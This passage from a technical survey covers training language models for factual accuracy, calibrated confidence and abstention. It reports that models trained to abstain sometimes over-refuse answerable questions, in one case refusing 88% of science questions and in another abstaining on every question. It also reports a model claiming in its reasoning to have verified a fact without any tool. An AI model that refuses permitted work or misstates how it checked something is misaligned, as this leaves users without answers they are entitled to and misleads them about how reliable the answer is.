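The all-or-nothing reward made both models more reliable but worse at creative writing, and their answers covered less of what the question asked for. The mixed reward led to fuller answers but a much smaller gain in support, especially on Qwen. Unlike *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the experiment used the stricter test, a learning rate three times as high, and a document with half of the prompts, so it is not a replication.

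Much of the improvement was in faithfulness to supplied documents. When Qwen3 4B answered from a document, training with the all-or-nothing reward roughly doubled the share of answers that were fully supported. When it wrote biographies from memory, that share fell from about 10% to at most 1%, whichever reward was used.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) reran both the VeriScore reward and the all-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, and reported a single score that combines precision with the number of supported claims.

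| Model | Untrained | RL, VeriScore | RL, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

In the rerun, Qwen3 8B's combined score on biographies only rose from 39.9 to 40.1. Such a score may not change if a model gains precision but loses true claims. But in the original experiment, the model kept its true claims and dropped about three quarters of the false ones, which should have clearly raised the score. Luo and colleagues were promoting a rival method, a form of supervised finetuning that teaches a model to leave out reasoning steps it marks as unreliable, and they may not have tuned the older methods carefully. Still, the large gains on small Qwen models need an independent replication.

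The best recent result is on a narrower task, answering questions about long records of user behaviour. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a model that reads these records in compressed form. The reward penalises fabrication, omissions, wrong dates and faulty reasoning, and also scores completeness. On 1,000 questions, fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5% and fully correct answers rose from 56% to 90%, while incomplete answers increased slightly. Checking is easier here than with VeriScore because the full record contains all the information needed to check an answer.

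### Rewards for single claims and steps

Like ordinary DPO, training with a single reward per answer discourages true claims in low-scoring answers as well as false ones. Several methods give more precise feedback, much as Mask-DPO does for preference pairs.

RLFH, which Xueru Wen and colleagues published in 2025, splits an answer into atomic claims, assesses the truth of each, and uses the assessments to reward different parts of the answer separately.

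FSPO, from Junyi Li and Hwee Tou Ng in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), scores the sentences of the reasoning that comes before the answer. If z_1 to z_N are the reasoning steps, the total reward is

R = R_answer + (1/N) Σ_j R_factuality(z_j)

A model that reaches the right answer through invented facts thus receives a lower reward than one whose steps are also true. The second term also lets the model learn when all its sampled answers are wrong.

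*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training, so the training loop doesn't have to search for evidence. It adds rewards for general quality and correct format, and a penalty for excessive length.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, use agreement between samples as the signal. Their method, step-level self-consistency GRPO, has the model compare each reasoning step with the other sampled answers. The score of step k in answer i is

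s_(i,k) = Σ_(j ≠ i) α_j · c_j

where c_j is +1 if answer j supports the step, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The weight α_j is 0.8 if answer j reached the right result and 0.2 if it did not. The method then slightly raises or lowers the advantage of each step. At the chosen setting, a step whose score is one standard deviation above the average for its answer has its weight changed by only 5%.

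| Method | What it scores | Outside source |
|---|---|---|
| RLFH | Atomic claims | Probably needed to judge truth |
| FSPO | Reasoning steps and the final answer | Reference texts and correct answers |
| Knowledge-Level Consistency RL | Facts on a checklist | No search during training |
| Step-level self-consistency GRPO | Agreement between reasoning steps | Correct final answers only |

Hu and colleagues expected agreement to work because many errors in reasoning concern things the model knows. They took the false steps from Qwen3 4B's reasoning and asked the model about each one separately. It answered correctly for about two thirds of the flawed solutions. The questions came from a dataset they also used for mathematical training, so many of the facts tested may be formulas rather than dates or names.

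On three hallucination tests, Qwen3 4B Instruct scored 0.9 to 1.7 points higher with their method than with plain GRPO. In the same comparison, FSPO beat plain GRPO on two of the tests but scored more than five points lower on TruthfulQA. As with voting, a false statement that the model repeats in every sample still earns a high agreement score.

### What the checker misses and what it costs

Checkers differ most in how they treat claims they find no evidence for. VeriScore counts such claims as unsupported, which could teach a model to avoid true but obscure facts. A verifier that looks only for contradictions accepts them, which could reward details too obscure for anyone to have written about.

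Checkers also disagree. Wang and colleagues had two models grade the same biographies from one trained version of the DeepSeek model, and one rated 16% of them as fully supported while the other rated 41%. A judge of general quality is even worse at checking facts. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected the factual error in one answer, such a judge raised its score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

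Both 2025 papers used different models to check answers in training and in the final evaluation, which reduces the risk that a model just learned one checker's quirks. Neither paper's main result relies on human fact-checking, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say they avoided because it costs about $4 per answer. For *KuaFu*, chance-corrected agreement between the model judges and people was 0.72 to 0.91.

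Automatic checking is cheaper, but it still takes a lot of time and computing power. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. They used 32 graphics processors for checking alone, as many as they used to update the model. Reading the whole answer in one pass, as the all-or-nothing method does, makes checking another two to four times faster. Self-consistency needs no search, but the extra comparisons make training over 40% slower.

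### Whether reasoning first helps

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two models that reason before they answer with similar models that answer directly. Both reasoning models had lower factual precision. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and also stated fewer supported facts. QwQ-32B scored 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B, but stated more supported facts (27.3 per answer, against 21.9). The researchers suspect the cause is reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which doesn't reward factual accuracy. The paired models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

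For short questions, reasoning can help a model retrieve what it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models can reach 10% to 20% of facts only by thinking first. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found that reasoning brings out answers that models could effectively not reach otherwise, even when the question needs no logical steps. But when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false, and choosing reasoning without invented facts improves accuracy. This supports the idea behind FSPO. These findings are also compatible with the rise in false answers that Zhao and colleagues saw with longer reasoning, since much of that rise came from questions the models had previously declined to answer.

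It is hard to tell how much the reasoning contributes to the Meta model's gain. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model named a founder and gave 1738 as the founding date. The trained model gave 1736 and named no founder. In its reasoning, it wrote of the hospital's address, "I've verified it before", although it had no search tool. The paper's results include no model trained with the same reward to answer without reasoning, so the reward may explain more of the gain than the reasoning does.

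## Training models to state calibrated confidence

The training methods described so far are meant to change the claims a model makes. Developers can also train a model to give a confidence level with each answer, such as "80%" or "fairly sure", so that readers can tell well-founded answers from guesses.

### Confidence compared with accuracy

Verbal confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Of all the answers a model gives with 90% confidence, nine in ten should be right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses three levels of confidence:

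| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 points |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. Here it is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 13 points.

If further training made the model state 70% confidence instead of 90%, and 50% instead of 60%, the calibration error would fall to zero, but the model would still give the same 46 wrong answers. Calibration changes how confidently a model states a falsehood, but the number of falsehoods falls only if someone withholds the low-confidence answers or if accuracy also rises. In this example, withholding the 20 least confident answers would remove 16 wrong ones and four right ones.

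A model that gets 54% of answers right could reach a calibration error of zero by writing "54%" after every answer, but readers couldn't use that number to judge which answers are more likely to be right. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 if the confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

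### GPT-3 on arithmetic

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) finetuned GPT-3 to state its confidence after its answers to arithmetic questions. They held the answers fixed, so the experiment could not reduce the number of wrong answers.

Supervised finetuning needs a correct confidence label for each answer, but nobody can observe the true probability that a single answer is right. "Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" used GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question as the label. If GPT-3 got 44% of one type of subtraction question right, every answer to that type was labeled "44%". This is crude, because an easy question gets the same label as harder ones of its type.

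The training set had about 10,000 examples, mostly addition and subtraction. One test set used multiplication and division, and the other had questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on this second set and 21% on the training tasks. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the average squared error of the confidence (multiplied by 100), which also rises when the confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

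| Source of the confidence | Several right answers: gap | Several right answers: squared error | Multiplication and division: gap | Multiplication and division: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage written by finetuned GPT-3 | 16.4 | 22.0 | 19.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, untrained | 33.7 | 37.4 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| The same percentage for every answer | 31.1 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 15.3 |

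The finetuned model was underconfident on questions with several right answers, but still did clearly better on them than the alternatives. On multiplication and division, giving every answer the same confidence percentage worked as well as the finetuned model or better. Much of the evidence for transfer therefore comes from the questions with several right answers, though the finetuned model also did best on those when Lin and colleagues trained it on multiplication and division instead.

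The model might have learned only to recognise questions that look hard. To test this, the researchers built a formula from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On questions with several right answers, the formula's squared error was 29.7, against 29.0 for finetuned GPT-3. On multiplication and division the formula did worse, with an error of 17.7 against 12.7. Putting 50 examples in GPT-3's prompt worked almost as well as finetuning it, which suggests that the model already represented something about its chances of being right and mainly had to learn how to express it.

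### A reward for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning needs no confidence labels if the reward is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being correct. If p is the stated confidence, one suitable reward is

2p − p² if the answer is correct, and −p² if it is wrong

If the answer has a true probability q of being correct, the expected reward is

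q · (2p − p²) + (1 − q) · (−p²) = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

Suppose a model states confidence p in an answer and scores 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected score is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q, where it equals q². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, and stating 95% scores 0.2375. Stating 95% instead of 60% raises the score by about 0.16 when the answer is right but lowers it by about 0.54 when it is wrong.

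The reward also favours better answers. A model that states its confidence accurately earns, on average, 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. But the incentive to improve an answer is stronger when it is already likely to be right. Raising the chance from 10% to 20% adds 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A plain reward of 1 for each right answer would add 0.10 in both cases.

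In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) define this reward as correctness (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong) minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between correctness and the stated confidence. The correctness term is necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. They warn that two earlier methods, which reward only calibration, carry this risk.

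The logarithmic score, which adds log p for a right answer and log(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence, is also proper, but its penalties have no limit. As a result, a model can earn more for an answer that is certain to be wrong than for one that is probably right. Even with a point for correctness, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would earn an average of 0.6 + 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4, or about −0.07, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would earn zero. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

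### RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with the Brier-based reward and GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers the question, analyzes what might be wrong with its answer, and then states a confidence between 0 and 1.

Each training question came from HotpotQA and included eight paragraphs of text. In two thirds of the examples, the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs that contain the answer, so the model often had too little information. The other six tests in the table cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

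| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| RL, correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

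When the model was trained only for correctness, its calibration error equaled the share of wrong answers in both columns. It must therefore have stated a confidence near 100% almost every time, which is consistent with its AUROC of 0.50. With RLCR, the AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tests.

RLCR did not reduce the share of wrong answers on HotpotQA, which was 37.9%, compared with 37.0% with the correctness reward. On the other tests, it lowered that share by about two percentage points. This gain did not recur when the researchers trained the model on mathematics, where accuracy on non-mathematical tests was 50.9% with RLCR and 52.5% with the correctness reward. RLCR still had the lower calibration error on those tests, at 25 points compared with 49.

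In one version of the mathematics experiment, Damani and colleagues finetuned the model before RLCR on 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. Outside mathematics, this version had the lowest calibration error, 18 points, but also the lowest accuracy, 43.8%. It gave more false answers than the untrained model, whose accuracy was 47.8%. They suspect that the finetuning made the model forget some of its earlier abilities.

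Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 3 to 9 points and cut its output by more than half. Asking the model trained for correctness to write one lowered its error only from 37 to 34 points.

Good confidence estimates can also raise accuracy. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. In their plots, averaged over seven tests, the weighted vote picked the right answer more often than an ordinary majority vote.

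### The same reward on other factual questions

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) used the same reward on factual questions. The calibration error fell from 38 to 5 points, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. These shares are somewhat uncertain because the paper defines its categories of wrong answers by confidence, but also says that a judge model assigned the categories while ignoring confidence.

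The paper also trains a model to write a warning marker during its reasoning whenever it reaches an unreliable step. The rewards are:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

Under these rewards, adding the marker increases the expected reward when the chance of a right answer is below 57%, so the marker works as a two-level statement of confidence. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of questions.

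Measured accuracy rose much more with this method, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the model may simply have learned to finish its answers in the required format. The grader read the answer from the last line, and the share of outputs with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Dividing accuracy by that share gives about 30% before training and 29% after.

### ConfTuner

RLCR scores one sampled confidence at a time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead grade the probabilities that the model gives to every possible confidence, from 0% to 100%. The model first answers the question, and the method then reads those probabilities at the position where the number comes next. The loss, which they call the tokenised Brier score, is

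L = Σ_i π_i · (y − i/100)²

Here π_i is the probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the answer was wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "50" a probability of 0.3. The loss is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.5², or about 0.64. Training lowers the loss by shifting probability towards smaller numbers. Li and colleagues prove that the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. The method needs only one answer per question and no confidence labels.

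Three models were trained on HotpotQA and tested on it and four other sets of questions. The last two columns show the average results on those four.

| Model | HotpotQA: before | HotpotQA: after | Other tests: before | Other tests: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 points | 4 points | 23 points | 13 points |
| Ministral 8B | 68 points | 10 points | 38 points | 21 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63 points | 42 points | 31 points | 25 points |

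ConfTuner lowered the calibration error of all three models, but Qwen's remained high even on its training questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen's error stayed at 13 points. The loss scores only the confidence, so it does not train a model to answer more questions correctly.

### When a model rarely tries low confidence

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, offer an explanation for why calibration rewards sometimes achieve less than they should. They sampled ten answers per question from three recent open models. All three usually stated one of a few high confidence values, even when the answer was wrong, and they stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers.

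Reinforcement learning can reward a low confidence only if the model sometimes samples one. If π_i is the probability of stating confidence c_i, u_i is the expected reward for stating it and J is the average reward over all confidences, the training signal for c_i is

∂J/∂η_i = π_i · (u_i − J)

where η_i is the logit of c_i. A tiny π_i makes the signal tiny, however good the value would be. Take an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and a model that can state only 95% or 30%. If it states 95% in 99 samples out of 100, the signal towards 30% is about 25 times weaker than if it stated each value half the time.

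The same formula applies to ConfTuner's loss, because its correction to each number also scales with that number's current probability. This might explain the weak results for Qwen, if that model started with nearly all its probability on a few high values.

Wang and colleagues ran RLCR on Qwen3 8B and found, as expected, that calibration error fell during training but the model kept using few distinct confidence values for each question. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They also say that AUROC did not improve during training, but in their final tests RLCR raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82.

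Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised finetuning before reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program marks the answers right or wrong.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the outcome of that answer (1 or 0). If 10 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 60% and the wrong ones 10%, which average out at the true success rate of 20%.
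3. The researchers draw equal numbers of answers for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%.
4. They finetune the model to write the target confidence after every answer, but to imitate the reasoning and the answer only where the answer is right.

The table shows the effect on Qwen3 8B, which trained on mathematics. The other tests are mostly factual questions.

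| Training of Qwen3 8B | Maths: accuracy | Maths: calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.3% | 34 points | 45.4% | 47 points |
| RL, correctness only | 64.2% | 32 points | 43.9% | 52 points |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 14 points | 46.4% | 25 points |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 14 points | 44.0% | 31 points |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 9 points | 45.7% | 18 points |

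CalibSFT also lowered calibration error for each of the four other reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. Across all five methods, accuracy averaged 1.2 points higher in mathematics and 1.5 points higher elsewhere than without CalibSFT. Outside mathematics, this only returned accuracy to about its original level, so the model gave about as many false answers as before training.

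Unlike Damani and colleagues' preliminary finetuning, this one did not reduce accuracy. This may be because CalibSFT does not train the model to imitate wrong solutions, but the two experiments also used different models and data.

### Why calibration transfers poorly

Calibration is nearly always worse outside the training domain. After RLCR on HotpotQA, calibration error was 3 points on HotpotQA and 21 on the other tests, and Damani and colleagues call their out-of-domain error "often high in an absolute sense". Their model could also assign high confidence to contradictory answers. They added up its confidence in the different answers it gave to the same question, which should total at most 100% if only one can be right. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on the other tests.

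Part of the problem may be that a model learns the usual level of confidence in its training data and stays too close to it. GPT-3 was underconfident when the new arithmetic questions were easier than the training questions, because it raised its confidence too little. The Qwen3 model lowered its confidence too little when the problems became harder.

Calibration error on new subjects can also fall while a model's confidence becomes less informative. With CalibSFT alone, the error outside mathematics fell from 47 to 25 points, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had become less confident overall and slightly worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, so the untrained model's ranking would have been more useful for discarding doubtful answers. Adding RLCR raised AUROC to 0.71.

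### Calibration through the prompt

Outside users cannot train a closed model, but they can change its prompt. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, have the model play a game first. It answers 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA with four options each, and states a confidence c each time. The score is

30 · log₂(4c) if right, and 30 · log₂(4(1 − c)/3) if wrong

Stating 25%, the chance of a random guess being right, always scores zero. At 90%, a right answer gains 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer gains 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The researchers then put a record of all 50 rounds before every new question, including the scores and a note on whether the model was overconfident. They add "Let's think step by step" after the question.

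Fang and colleagues report that REHEARSE lowered calibration error by 58% and raised accuracy, on average, across four models and three sets of questions. Testing its two parts separately showed where the gains came from.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63.5% | 31 points |
| Record of the game | 62.6% | 28 points |
| Step-by-step instruction | 77.8% | 17 points |
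| Both | 77.4% | 13 points |

Step-by-step reasoning produced all of the gain in accuracy and most of the drop in calibration error. Much of this improvement came from one set of maths problems, on which Llama 3.1 8B went from 13% to 82% correct with both step-by-step reasoning and the record of the game. The record of the game reduced calibration error by three or four points. For o3-mini, the strongest model without any help, the full method reduced the error only from 10 to 9 points.

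The exact scoring rule seems to matter little here. The researchers also tried a game that adds c − 0.25 for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. This rule is not strictly proper, although they describe it that way. Its expected value is (2q − 1)(c − 0.25), where q is the chance of being right, so a player with a 60% chance should state the highest confidence allowed. Yet calibration differed by only about one point from the result with the logarithmic rule. The models probably responded to the record of their own overconfidence rather than to the scoring incentive.

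### Confidence in long answers

A single confidence percentage is of little use for a biography with 30 claims. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, a medical report might give condition A a 60% chance and mention B and C as alternatives. A doctor who reads many such reports should find that about 60% of the diagnoses with that confidence are correct.

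Band and colleagues train Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first, which they call summary distillation, the base model writes many answers to the same open-ended request. Another model merges them into one paragraph and states a confidence for each claim based on how many answers contain it. If 90% of the answers name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the paragraph should mention both with matching confidence. They then finetune Llama on these paragraphs.

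At this point the confidence reflects only agreement between samples, so a misconception that the model repeats every time gets a high value. The second stage can correct this, because it uses questions with known answers. The model writes a paragraph about the topic of a question, a simulated reader forecasts the answer from that paragraph, and the reward is

R = log f(y)

where f(y) is the probability that the reader's forecast gives to the true answer y. Suppose the true answer is Blur. A paragraph that leads the reader to give Blur 5% earns −3.0, and one that leads the reader to give it 40% earns −0.9. The logarithmic score works here, although it fails in a reward like RLCR's, because it measures the probability of the true answer. A paragraph with only false claims would leave the reader with little probability on the truth and earn a very low reward.

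As with short answers, the main benefit was more accurate confidence. Band and colleagues report that the trained model was significantly better calibrated than strong baselines finetuned for factuality, with comparable accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies, none of which were part of the training.

### Numbers, phrases and readers

Percentages are easy to score, but people more often use phrases such as "probably". Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to express confidence using five words from "lowest" to "highest", and then using five arbitrary names, including "john" and "sam". The names worked very slightly better, so the finetuned model seems to have treated the words as codes for ranges of probability, with little help from their ordinary meanings.

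Li and colleagues trained their models to state confidence as percentages, then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead. The models still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the baselines did, though slightly less well than with percentages. The researchers reported only AUROC for this test because "medium" has no defined probability.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B separately on four formats, using CalibSFT followed by RLCR:

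| Format | Maths: calibration error | Maths: AUROC | Other tests: calibration error | Other tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 16 points | 0.80 | 20 points | 0.68 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 9 | 14 points | 0.84 | 17 points | 0.69 |
| Probabilities in steps of 0.05 | 12 points | 0.86 | 19 points | 0.71 |
| Probabilities in steps of 0.01 | 9 points | 0.86 | 18 points | 0.71 |

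Finer confidence scales helped in mathematics, the subject the model was trained on. On the other tests, calibration error differed little between scales, and the ten-level scale did best. Using a scale of only three words lost some information, but moving to an unfamiliar subject lost much more.

Whether people benefit from calibrated confidence depends on how they interpret it. In the main results for RLCR, ConfTuner and CalibSFT, a program reads the stated confidence and compares it with the correct answer. Band and colleagues also tested their model with human readers, and the linguistically calibrated text did better. This is evidence that people adjust their forecasts to the confidence in a text, at least when an experiment asks them for a forecast.

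This result is weaker evidence that readers make better decisions. The case for better decisions rests on a mathematical argument that calibrated forecasts let people correctly estimate their average loss from each possible action. The argument assumes that people then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. It also applies only to readers who interpret the text as the simulated reader did in training, but "fairly sure" may mean 60% to one person and 90% to another.

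## Training models to abstain

When a model states its confidence, the reader still has to decide whether to use the answer. Developers can also train the model to reply "I don't know" when its answer would probably be wrong.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has a chance q of being right, its expected score is

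q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Answering has a positive expected score only if q, the chance of being right, is greater than λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With λ = 1, a model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and with λ = 3 the threshold rises to 75%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average at λ = 1 and loses 0.6 at λ = 3. Most benchmarks use λ = 0, which makes the threshold zero. Researchers call answering only above the threshold Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input.

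### R-Tuning and over-refusal

*R-Tuning* (2023), by Hanning Zhang and colleagues, teaches a model when to abstain through supervised finetuning. The developers first ask the model every training question. They then add "I am sure" to the correct answer in the training data if the model got the question right, and "I am unsure" if it didn't. A variant called R-Tuning-R replaces the answers to missed questions with refusals such as "I do not know the answer". It refused unanswerable questions at a very high rate, while ordinary finetuned models seldom did.

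Later papers mostly test a version that replaces answers, and models trained this way can refuse far too many questions. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google. On other questions from the same set, wrong answers fell from 55% to 18%, but right answers also fell from 39% to 25%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the finetuned model refused 88% of the questions and got 10% right, compared with 82% right for the original model.

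One possible reason is that the model learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments, and multiple-choice questions looked unlike its training data. But the problem is not universal. Gekhman and colleagues' relabelling lowered accuracy by only about seven points, and Qwen2.5 7B refused 45% of the science questions after the same training as Llama.

### How reinforcement learning erodes refusal

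Reinforcement learning for correct answers makes models less likely to abstain. It usually gives a refusal the same reward as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured this effect in four models trained on about 40,000 competition maths problems. The training cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80% in some cases, even though every training problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if necessary.

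To restore refusals, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. They manually checked 300 edited problems from o3-mini and another model, and judged 87% of o3-mini's edits sound. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with edited ones and rewarded only refusals on those. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture. SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live, and AMC is a set of 40 competition problems.

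| Model | SelfAware: refused | Edited maths: refused | AMC: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models recovered most of their ability to refuse, but their scores fell by three to eight points on AMC and by up to five on school maths. The smallest model's AMC score fell by ten points, and it still hardly ever refused an edited problem.

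Shi and colleagues conclude that the skill carries over from maths to factual questions. The SelfAware results support this only in part, because all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused factual questions indiscriminately would have scored just as well. The reward also teaches a narrower skill than Chow's rule requires. Refusing an answerable problem earns nothing, however hard the problem is, so the model learns to spot defective questions but has no incentive to abstain on sound ones it can't solve.

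### TruthRL's three-valued reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer on any question, which is the scoring rule above with λ = 1. The model is trained with GRPO, which compares the rewards of samples for the same question. A two-valued reward gives both an abstention and a wrong answer −1, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. The three-valued reward gives the abstention a higher score.

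The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The two-valued reward version uses the same method but scores abstentions as errors.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents: untrained | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Two-valued reward | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31% | 21% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents: untrained | 38% | 54% | 8% |
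| Two-valued reward | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no documents: untrained | 23% | 61% | 16% |
| Two-valued reward | 29% | 71% | 1% |
| TruthRL | 19% | 13% | 69% |

Most of the errors that training eliminated became abstentions. When Llama had documents to read, it also answered more questions correctly than before training, but a model trained with the two-valued reward was eight points more accurate still. The drop in hallucinations reported in the abstract, from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from one of the more favourable tests, on which Llama's accuracy rose from 49% to 57%. When the models answered from memory alone, accuracy fell slightly for Llama and by four points for Qwen.

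### Changing the reward for "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining and kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1. If abstaining earns *a*, answering has a higher expected reward only when *q*, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. They trained two small models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

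| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The first row matches what Chow's rule predicts. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never beats guessing. In later rows, Qwen lost correct answers gradually, while Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% in one step and then reached 100%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump is far too large to be chance.

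Jha and colleagues therefore recommend a moderate reward chosen for each model. That didn't help Granite on open-ended maths problems. The untrained model abstained on only 0.03% of them, too few for training to reinforce, and after training it never abstained. But when the researchers first finetuned Granite on "I don't know" labels chosen by R-Tuning's method, then trained it with an abstention reward of 0, it refused 96% of the maths problems.

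### Making the reward depend on the question

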